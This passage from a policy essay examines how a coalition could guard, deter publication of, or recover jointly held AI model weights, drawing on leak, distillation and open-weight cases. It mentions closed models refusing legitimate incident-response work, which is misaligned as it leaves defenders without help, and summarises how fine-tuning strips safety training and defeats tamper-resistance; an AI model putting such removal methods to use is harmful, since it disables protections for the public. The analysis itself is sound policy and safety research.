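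The model also assumes that the voters are the right people to decide. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a decision by three parties may affect millions of people, and that there are moral grounds for giving those people a say. They also suggest that if a country wants a vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result, the others might fairly exclude it. A member of a joint project with a plaintext copy of the weights could be in that position.

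### Objections to the curse

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts the calculation but stresses that it applies only to naive parties, who act on their own impressions without considering what they can infer from the others not publishing. In its example, 15 scientists could each publish a risky paper, and each scientist's impression of its value is right 75% of the time. If good and bad papers are equally common, and publishing a bad one is as serious a mistake as withholding a good one, a rational scientist with a favourable impression publishes with a probability of only about 15%.

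In this example, the essay's formulas give a 43% chance that someone publishes a harmful paper, compared with 99% for naive scientists. The rational scientists also leave a useful paper unpublished 18% of the time. A majority vote would be wrong less than 2% of the time for either kind of paper. The objection makes the curse considerably weaker, but it also adds to the case for deciding together.

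Bostrom and colleagues raise a historical objection. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with the same access presumably thought he should not. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* adds examples such as Harriet Tubman and Oskar Schindler, and argues that society already punishes dissent so heavily that another rule in favour of conformity would mostly slow progress. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They also accept that the curse may have done good in the past by offsetting too much deference to authority.

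The essay makes a partial exception for weapons technology, on the grounds that caution is justified there, but adds that the dangers are already widely understood. A joint AI model might fall under that exception. A keyholder who discovered that a partner had secretly trained the model to serve its own interests would be in Ellsberg's position, and the public might well want to know. But the keyholder could publish the evidence without publishing the weights, and the founding agreement could protect its right to do so.

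Armstrong (2016) argues in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that institutions often limit the problem. A city could probably afford to start cooling the planet with sulphate particles, but it is very unlikely to do so over the world's objections, because governments are used to negotiating about such matters. He expects the curse to matter most for rare disasters, weakly regulated fields and new technologies, and names future AI as an example of all three. A joint project would be the kind of institution he describes, though new and untested.

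Self-interest makes publication more likely than it is in the model. Suppose one of the five parties would gain a private benefit of 1 from publication, which exactly offsets the general harm of −1 in its own calculation. That party would publish half the time even if it were unbiased about the harm, and the overall chance of publication would rise from 58% to 75%. The private benefit would also remain after the parties shared their evidence.

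### What companies' releases show

So far, companies that released open-weight models were each deciding about their own models. DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, and several other Chinese laboratories then released open models too. The clearest sign of DeepSeek's influence is that Baidu, according to Epoch AI, gave up its commitment to closed models with ERNIE 4.5 and cited DeepSeek as one of its reasons.

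Meta has repeatedly changed its position on open models. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay titled *Open Source AI is the Path Forward*. According to later reports, Meta discussed dropping an open model called Behemoth in favour of a closed one, and planned to keep its next generation closed. By April 2026, Epoch AI was reporting that Meta meant to "eventually" offer open versions. In July 2026 Zuckerberg called open source an important force against the concentration of power, according to *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？* (吕, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai. A joint arrangement that has to last for decades would need to survive many such changes.

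Moonshot AI published the weights of its K3 model on 27 July 2026, according to Chang (2026), *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*. In its announcement, *Kimi K3开放日*, the company said it wanted to speed up the spread of advanced AI and promote research on AGI. It also published a technical report and some of its training software. The licence lets anyone use the model for internal work or build it into products, and sets terms for other uses.

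Other developers reacted before K3's weights were out. Alibaba's Qwen team announced that its next large model would be open. Lambert calls this a big change, and Epoch AI had seen Alibaba leaning towards closed releases a few months earlier. K3 may not have been the only cause, because China's president, Xi Jinping, committed the country to openness in a speech at about the same time. The timing fits a pattern in which one release leaves other developers with less to lose by releasing their own models, since a model loses some of its commercial value once a similar one is free.

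Keyholders would face the same pressure. As published models from outside the coalition approach the joint model's abilities, each member has less to lose by publishing. But publishing would also do less harm and be less useful as a threat.

These companies' record can't show how often a keyholder would defy an agreement, because the companies had every right to publish, risked mainly their own investment and broke no promise to a partner. A keyholder would face penalties that the companies did not, but it would also be giving away a model that others had largely paid for. The companies' models were also behind the strongest ones. The blogger scaling01 (2026) estimates in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that K3 trails the frontier by 4.4 to 5.3 months on an index of general capability, but by less than two months on an index weighted towards everyday programming and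 office work. Developers who are behind have more reason to publish than a coalition with the world's best model, which would have a lead to protect.

### The case for open weights

K3 also prompted the strongest recent statement in favour of open models, Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). According to Lü's article, 25 companies and organisations had signed it when it appeared on 24 July. Nine days later, Willison (2026) counted 235 companies in *Open letters about AI development*, including NVIDIA, Amazon and OpenAI.

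Much of the letter is about economics. Start-ups, universities and public bodies can build on an open model without paying to train one, and choose a small specialised model for routine work. A customer that runs a model on its own machines need not depend on one provider or hand over its data. This argument would appeal to the smaller members of a coalition, whose access to the joint model might depend on a data centre in another country.

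Supporters of open weights argue that closed models also fail on safety, since attackers can breach them and outsiders may be unable to detect their faults. If a few companies control the most advanced models, each company is a single point of failure. Open weights, they say, let many more people look for vulnerabilities and develop safeguards, and give defenders tools comparable to those attackers have.

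Brand describes a case from July 2026 that supports the last point. After an AI agent attacked Hugging Face, the company tried to analyse the attack with GPT and Claude, but the models' safeguards blocked the work, so it had to use GLM, a weaker Chinese open-weight model. Lambert concludes that banning such models in the United States would hold back American defenders while attackers elsewhere kept using them.

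The letter concedes the main drawback of releasing weights, which is that the developer can no longer control them and modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse.

### The case against

Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, mainly objects to open models because a developer can no longer revoke access, update the safeguards or prevent misuse once it has released the weights. A provider can correct a mistake in a model it hosts, but a mistake in a published model stays in every copy whose owner wants to keep it.

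Amodei also disputes that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In a statement Anthropic published three days after the letter, he worries most about biology. A sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily obtained materials, but developing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case. He therefore wants developers to test powerful models rigorously before release, and says Anthropic has never advocated banning open-weight models as a category.

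Much of this disagreement depends on how fast defenders can act in a particular field. If an open model finds a flaw in a program, the program's developers can use the same model to repair it and send the repair to users over the internet. Vaccinating a population takes longer, even with a model's help. The Hugging Face case is therefore good evidence for open models in cybersecurity but tells us little about biology. Pre-release tests could settle part of the question, though they may miss abilities that people later add by further training.

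Both sides have money at stake. 吕 points out that NVIDIA sells more chips when more people run models, that Meta's free models undercut its rivals' subscriptions, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares whose value depended on closed models. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warned that safety rules could protect the largest companies from competition. In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) accuses Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes such models good. The arguments may still be right, but these interests are a reason to check them carefully.

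Companies' positions also changed quickly. Two days before the letter came out, Axios had described OpenAI as sharing Anthropic's opposition to open models. Masnick reports that OpenAI and Google were not among the first signatories but joined within days, after coverage had focused on their absence. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) called Anthropic the most prominent holdout.

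The argument about concentrated power is weaker for a jointly held model because several parties already share control, but it still applies, since nine governments are a small group. The argument about attackers is stronger if the joint model is well ahead of every published one, because defenders would have had no time to prepare. A keyholder might still find the case for openness convincing, which would be a good reason to propose a vote on publication but a poor reason to publish without one, since the partners would be weighing the same uncertain evidence.

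### Deterring publication

Suppose a party would gain G from publishing, and the others would identify and punish it with probability q. If it acts purely on expected gain, a penalty S deters it when

q · S > G.

To deter a party that expects to gain $3 billion and thinks it has a 60% chance of being caught, the penalty would have to exceed $5 billion. That is close to the projected cost of a leading training run in 2028, and very large even for a rich country. The partners would also have to collect it from a government that had just broken the agreement.

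Deposits solve the problem of collection, because each party pays in advance and a neutral agent keeps the money of any party that publishes. But nine deposits of $5 billion each would tie up $45 billion, about twice the projected cost of a leading computing cluster. The parties would also need an impartial body to decide who was responsible for a release, because members might have a financial interest in blaming one another. They should keep a departing member's deposit for as long as that member could still have a plaintext copy of the weights, since a member that has its money back would lose little by publishing.

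The threat of losing future access could be a cheaper deterrent. A member that values the joint model at $1 billion a year and expects the project to last another ten years would lose up to $10 billion if the others excluded it. In the project's last year it would lose only $1 billion, so the deterrent weakens just when members may be preparing to leave. It is also weaker for a member that has a good distilled student model.

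These sums matter most to a party that wants money. A government that considers publication a moral duty, or that wants to hurt a former partner, may accept the cost. This is a serious limitation because any one of the nine parties could publish, so deterrence has to work on the most determined of them.

Hidden marks in each member's copy raise q, though a member could blame hackers for the leak. The agreement could avoid this dispute by making each member liable for any leak of its copy, whatever the cause. Members would then have a strong reason to guard their copies, but also a reason to conceal a theft. The watermark tests suggest that a published student model is much harder to trace.

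Export rules do little to stop a party from publishing weights, because they tend to exempt published material. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued export controls on the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule exempted models with published weights, just as American export controls generally exempt published information. A company might therefore have needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign laboratory but not to publish them. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would withdraw the rule.

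Export law can still restrict access to a model that its owner hosts. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) reports that the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models in June. This worked because Anthropic had kept the weights and could switch off the service.

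A joint agreement would therefore have to forbid unauthorised publication expressly, and each member would have to make it a crime under its own law. The prospect of prison might deter an official or engineer with access to the file, but not a government that had decided to publish, because a government can usually change its own law.

The parties can also weaken a member's motive to publish alone by agreeing in advance when they will publish. For example, they could promise to release each version once it has passed joint tests for dangerous abilities and a published model from outside the coalition has matched it in the most sensitive fields. A member that believes in openness would then have a reason to wait. The promise would not deter a member that wanted to end the coalition's lead before outside models caught up, so protected computation would remain the only barrier that does not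 depend on the members' intentions.

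## How far each route can be undone

How much of an escape the parties can undo depends on whether they can recall every copy, stop people from using the copies that remain, or make the knowledge in a copy useless, and on whether the holder's advantage fades as other models improve. These factors differ for a leaked file, a stored set of answers and a published student model.

### Why new keys do not help

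After an escape, the keyholders may first think of changing the key or the shares. In the toy scheme from the first section, the key was 5 and the shares were (1, 8), (2, 11) and (3, 14). To refresh the shares, a dealer picks a random line through zero, such as 6x, and adds its values to the old shares modulo 17. The new shares are (1, 14), (2, 6) and (3, 15). Any two new shares still give 5, but an old share no longer works with a new one. For example, the old (1, 8) and the new (3, 15) give 13.

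Refreshing the shares helps against a thief who collects them one at a time. The parties can also encrypt the file again under a new key, which shuts out anyone who has the old one. But both measures protect only the file in the vault, not a plaintext copy or a student model. New keys help only where a copy has stayed encrypted or has never left secure hardware.

### A hosted model that its owner switched off

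The owner of a hosted model can still stop everyone from using it, because nobody else has the weights. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to share Claude Fable 5 or the more powerful Claude Mythos 5 with any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Spencer Fane, says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply and the models were offline for 18 days. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's announcement on 30 June that the department had lifted the controls. Customers regained access to Fable 5 the next day, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

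Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* points out that foreign customers of such services can use a capability while the weights typically stay in the United States. A joint service would have the same advantage as long as nobody had exported the weights.

Keeping a useful model switched off is harder than switching it off. Lawfare noted during the shutdown that both sides wanted a quick settlement, and that the government wanted one because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry. Coalition members would feel similar pressure once their ministries and companies relied on the joint model.

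A shutdown also can't retrieve answers that users have already stored. Fable 5 had been public for only three days when Anthropic took it offline. Yet the American agencies said in their September advisory that Moonshot used data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which it unveiled on 17 July. If the agencies are right, Moonshot collected the data either in those three days or in the weeks after 1 July.

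### Takedowns of leaked and published weights

After LLaMA leaked in 2023, Meta tried to remove it from the web. On 6 March, three days after the torrent appeared, Meta asked Hugging Face to take down copies, and the platform complied. Vice reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, cautioned users against uploading the weights. On 20 March, in its *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), Meta asked GitHub to remove a repository with a script that downloaded the model. Meta named only this repository but stated that most or all of the copies other users had made of it infringed too, so GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories.

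Takedown notices work against platforms, which can be contacted and usually comply, but not against a torrent or the many people who have already downloaded the weights.

Copies of LLaMA later reappeared publicly. The Hugging Face page *llama-7b*, which hosts a copy uploaded by a third party, shows 193,615 downloads in one month. It also lists 590 adapters (small additions such as those made with LoRA) and 17 fine-tuned models that users had built on the copy. The page includes a request that people use the copy only if Meta has approved them. In October 2026, more than three and a half years after the leak, a timeline in the Harvard guest lecture *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) still linked to the same uploader's copy of the 65-billion-parameter version.

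These figures overstate Meta's failure somewhat. Download counts include automated and repeated downloads. Meta also had little reason to keep pursuing copies of an older model after it published Llama 2 for much wider use in July 2023. Mistral's chief executive did not demand the removal of the leaked miqu-1-70b, and only suggested that the uploader might credit the company. So these cases don't show how much a determined owner could have removed from the large platforms. But neither company could delete the copies on private machines.

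Withdrawing a model quickly does not undo its release either. In April 2024 Microsoft researchers published WizardLM 2, then deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*, several people had already downloaded the model and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face. A coalition that must first collect six of nine votes is likely to act more slowly than Microsoft, which had full rights to the model.

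A copy that one laboratory secretly keeps is in principle easier to recall than a published one, because only one holder has to give it up. The parties would have to find out about it first, and even then the laboratory could not prove it had deleted every copy. An amnesty for laboratories that report their own copies might recover more of them than the threat of a penalty would, particularly forgotten backups.

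### Undoing distillation at each stage

Distillation gives the parties several chances to interrupt it, and each is harder to use than the one before.

**Stopping the queries** works at once, but only for answers the distiller has not yet collected.

**Deleting the dataset** requires the distiller's cooperation. At about four bytes per token, R1's 4.3-billion-token fine-tuning dataset takes up 17 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card. The file is ordinary text, so it looks much less suspicious than a 400-gigabyte file of weights, and inspectors who find it still have to show where it came from.

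**Halting the training run** leaves little time. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter and token, so one pass over 4.3 billion tokens with a 32-billion-parameter student takes

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (4.3 × 10⁹) ≈ 8.3 × 10²⁰ operations.

A server with eight chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, finishes one pass in three days. Several passes would take a week or two. Inspectors who watch for very large training runs would hardly notice a job this size. A campaign using hundreds of billions of tokens and a much larger student would be more visible, because it needs a data centre.

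**The student can be withdrawn** while its owner runs it only as a hosted service. Once the owner has published the weights, withdrawal fails for the same reasons as with LLaMA. Other developers may also have trained models on the student's answers before it is withdrawn. CNAS warns that once one Chinese developer has acquired an American model's abilities, the others can freely distil from that developer. An order against the first student would not cover these later models, and their developers may not know which of their training texts derive from the original teacher.

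Parameter extraction is currently easier to undo. If someone has recovered only the last layer, the parties can make that layer worthless by replacing the joint model with a newly trained one. If a future method recovers all the weights, they will be as hard to recall as a leaked file.

### Orders to delete a model

Regulators have sometimes ordered a company to delete a model along with the data behind it. In 2021 a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required Everalbum, a photo app, to delete the face-recognition models it had developed with its users' pictures. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms derived from data it had collected from children without their parents' consent. The FTC's December 2023 settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid went further, requiring the company to delete its face-recognition images and any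 algorithms built with them, and to tell third parties to do the same.

Such an order could in principle cover a student model, its dataset and copies held by business partners. But these cases concerned people's photographs and personal data, so they support the remedy itself more than its use against distillation. The companies were also American, had known addresses and wanted to stay in business. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had already shut down when the FTC issued a similar order against it in 2019.

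The process was also slow. Rite Aid stopped using its system in 2020, three years before the settlement. After a delay that long, a competitor would already have had most of the benefit of a distilled model.

Such orders are even harder to enforce abroad. In October 2022 France's data protection authority fined Clearview AI, an American face-recognition company, €20 million and told it to delete the data of people in France. In 2023 the authority added €5.2 million because Clearview had sent no proof of compliance. An American order to delete a model in China would be similarly hard to enforce. A government can still forbid companies in its own territory to host or sell the model, which limits its commercial use there but doesn't affect copies abroad.

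If a member state of the coalition held the copy, the International Court of Justice could decide a dispute between it and the other members only if the states involved had accepted the court's jurisdiction. The founding agreement could include that acceptance, along with duties to delete copies and student models and to admit inspectors. Licences for open models already impose a similar duty to delete on private users. According to ConductAtlas, a site that analyses companies' terms, Meta may end the Llama 3 licence for any breach, and the user must then delete the weights and everything derived from them. Meta can use this right only if it learns of the breach.

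### Making a copy's knowledge useless

If the parties can't remove an escaped copy, they may still be able to protect what it threatens. They could use the joint model to find and repair the software flaws that the copy would also find. The two models have the same abilities, but the parties probably have more computing power and can ask software companies for help.

Repairs also carry a risk, because a repair reveals where the flaw was. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, describes how the Chinese open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks, using fixes that had been published but not yet shipped to users. The attacks cost roughly $1,000 each and needed only one click from the victim. Software companies could shorten the exposure by shipping a repair as soon as they publish it, but equipment that nobody updates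 would stay exposed for much longer.

Another approach is to build protection into the weights before anyone takes them. Ordinary safety training offers little protection because anyone with the weights can train it away. In *Badllama 3* (2024), Dmitrii Volkov used a single GPU to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3, which took one minute for the 8-billion-parameter version and half an hour for the 70-billion-parameter version. Some published models carry out harmful tasks without any such retraining. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or risky biology tasks in a test by the non-profit SaferAI.

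Tamper-resistant training tries to make safeguards survive further training. Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues published the best-known method, TAR, in 2024. It repeatedly simulates an attack on the model during training and adjusts the weights to make the attack less effective. They reported that the safeguards held for hundreds of steps of hostile fine-tuning. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues re-examined TAR and another defence in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, presented in 2025, and found that small changes to the attack, such as different training settings, could defeat safeguards that had looked durable. For as long as a copy of the model exists, an attacker who has it can keep trying attacks that the defender did not simulate.

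Filtering the training data has given better results, because a model can't be made to reveal facts it never learned. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, removing texts related to biological threats from the data for some of them. The filtered models were as good as the others at unrelated tasks. They also substantially resisted attempts to teach them the missing material for up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text, performing over ten times better than models protected by the earlier methods.

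At six operations per parameter per token, that attack takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, or less than nine hours on a single chip at the speed assumed above. Computing power is therefore a weak barrier. Collecting hundreds of millions of tokens of good specialist text may be harder. An attacker can also get around the filter without any training. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when it was included in the prompt or the model could search for it.

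Filtering training data only partly suits a joint project. It removes facts, but it would probably do less about a general skill such as programming, which a model needs for harmless work and can also use to attack computers. A filtered model is also less useful to parties who want to study the dangerous subject. They could train two versions, keep the unfiltered one in the vault and allow exports only of the filtered one. They have to decide this before training, since filtering can't change a copy that has already escaped.

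The parties can at least estimate in advance how dangerous a copy could become. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned the model to be as harmful as possible in biology and hacking. The fine-tuned model was still less capable in these areas than o3, which OpenAI already offered as a hosted service. Such a test is weak evidence of what attackers will be able to do with later methods.

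### Computing power as a brake

A very large model such as Kimi K3 needs at least a whole server of modern chips, which limits how much work an escaped copy can do. At 2,000 tokens a second, a server would produce 173 million a day. Six servers would match the billion tokens a day that 100,000 people used in the earlier example, so a ministry or a medium-sized company could easily run the copy for its own staff. Serving a whole population, or running a research programme with many thousands of AI agents, takes far more machines, which are harder to buy in secret and use a noticeable amount of electricity.

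A holder can also get around the brake by distilling the copy. One server would take about 25 days to write 4.3 billion tokens, and a 32-billion-parameter student trained on them would run on far cheaper hardware, though it would be somewhat less capable. Small models have been catching up in any case, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that those small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year or less.

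Some harms need very little computing power. An ordinary criminal could afford the attacks in the Firefox experiment, which cost $1,000 each. The need for computing power therefore restrains a holder who wants to compete with the coalition much more than one who wants to do damage once.

### How quickly the advantage fades

Escaped models may matter less than they seem to if better ones soon replace them. The frontier lag gives an idea of how soon. If open-weight models normally trail the frontier by six months and someone publishes the world's best model today, then in six months anyone should be able to legally download one about as good.

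On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the frontier in general ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models' scores on an index that combines many tests. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier leading open-weight models were between 71 days (Meta's Llama 3.1) and 130 days (DeepSeek-R1) behind at release.

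In cybersecurity, the lag is longer. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report an October comparison in which GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model, scored 160. GPT-5.4, released in March, scored 157, and GPT-5.5, released in April, scored 162, which puts the lag at six or seven months. They warn that some scores are based on only a few tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts the lag of two slightly older open models at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

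Other measurements vary with the tests used. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in general ability from January to May 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 sets of tests, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can train towards public questions, deliberately or not. All these figures cover only models that companies have released. If a coalition did not release its model, its lead over the best public model could be much greater, and an escaped copy would stay valuable for longer.

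Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) allows a rough calculation of how long catching up takes. It compares the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The best closed models manage tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones do. If the length that open models can handle doubles every T months, they close a gap of ratio r in

T · log₂ r months.

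Mozilla gives a doubling time of 3.9 months for open models. Closing a 1.74-fold gap takes about 0.8 doublings, so open models would match a fixed copy of today's best closed model in about three months.

Experience supports the general claim. DeepSeek-R1, which caused alarm in January 2025, scored 139.3 on Epoch AI's capabilities index. That August, OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b, which scored 139.6 with less than a fifth of the parameters. Someone who had stolen R1 and kept it secret would have had an advantage for about half a year. Methods spread too. Epoch AI reports that a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release.

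An escaped copy's advantage over others fades, but it can still do everything it could do on the day it escaped. GLM 5.3, for example, was half a year behind the frontier when it produced its Firefox attacks. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon will still be able to do so in ten years, unless defences have improved by then. Obsolescence is therefore some reassurance to parties worried about a rival, but very little if they fear that someone will use the model for a particular act.

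The holder may also improve the copy by training it further, or train a better base model on the stored answers.

### The four routes compared

The table covers the case where the escape has already happened and the rest of the world continues to develop AI. It includes hosted access for comparison.

| What has escaped | Can the parties recall it? | Can they stop its use? | Can they make its knowledge useless? | Does the advantage fade? |
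|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers collected for distillation | No, unless the distiller cooperates | They can stop new queries, but rarely the training | Only through outside defences, such as repairing flaws | Partly, but a better base model can make the answers more useful |
| A distilled student | Only before others copy or distil it | Yes, if its owner hosts it and obeys an order | Only through outside defences | Yes, within months |
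| The last layer, recovered through queries | No | There is little use to stop | Yes, by replacing the joint model | Yes, with the next model |
| An authorized copy, kept or leaked | Perhaps, if one known holder has it, but without proof | Yes in secure hardware, otherwise only through courts or inspectors | Through outside defences, and through filtering if it came before training | Yes, within months |
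| Published weights | No | Only on large platforms and in large data centres | As for an authorized copy | Yes, and the publisher has no exclusive advantage to begin with |
| Hosted access, without an escape | Nothing to recall except stored answers | Yes, within hours | Not necessary | Not applicable |

Most of the reassuring entries are in the last column, and they all depend on the assumption that development continues.

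### When the frontier stands still

Parties who want to deliberate before anyone uses a more powerful model may agree to stop improving AI in the meantime, and may persuade or compel others to stop too. During such a pause, an escaped copy does not fall behind, because no better models are being developed.

Suppose that public models trail the joint model by six months, that the parties deliberate for five years, and that a copy escapes on the first day. The outcome depends on who continues to make progress:

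| Who continues to improve their models | How long the copy is ahead of public models | Where the copy stands after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6 months | Five years behind the frontier |
| Only outsiders | 6 months | Level with the joint model, with both four and a half years behind public models |
| Nobody | 5 years | Level with the best model in the world |

The middle row assumes that outsiders keep their usual pace without new frontier models to learn from, which is optimistic if distillation has been helping them. If they did keep that pace, custody would achieve little, because after six months anyone could download a model as good as the one in custody.

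In the last row, the holder's advantage lasts ten times as long as the frontier lag suggests. A copy may also escape later in the deliberation. If it is equally likely to escape at any time in the five years, it stays at the frontier for the rest of the deliberation, which is two and a half years on average, compared with just under six months if everyone continues to improve.

Mozilla's figures support the same conclusion about a slowdown. If the doubling time for open models rose tenfold, from 3.9 months to 39, they would take about 31 months to match the copy instead of three. If they stopped improving, they would never match it.

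A lag counted in days hides this effect. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, although its score had not changed. Counted this way, a copy that escaped on the first day of a complete five-year standstill would be five years behind at the end, even though no better model existed. During a standstill, the parties should compare scores instead.

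A holder who ignores the standstill can even move ahead of the joint model. If the holder improves the copy at a tenth of the normal pace, after five years it will be six months of normal progress ahead. That could be enough to settle the questions the parties were still discussing. The holder would need computing power, so limits on large training runs would have to apply to everyone for as long as the deliberation lasted. Better training methods could make those limits less effective each year.

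The parties can use the same five years to reduce the harm a copy could do. They can repair software, replace equipment that cannot be updated, and develop and stockpile vaccines, with the joint model's help if they permit that use. Five years is long enough for much of this work, but six months is not. None of it would protect them against a holder who uses the copy for persuasion, planning or its own research, because those uses do not depend on a repairable flaw.
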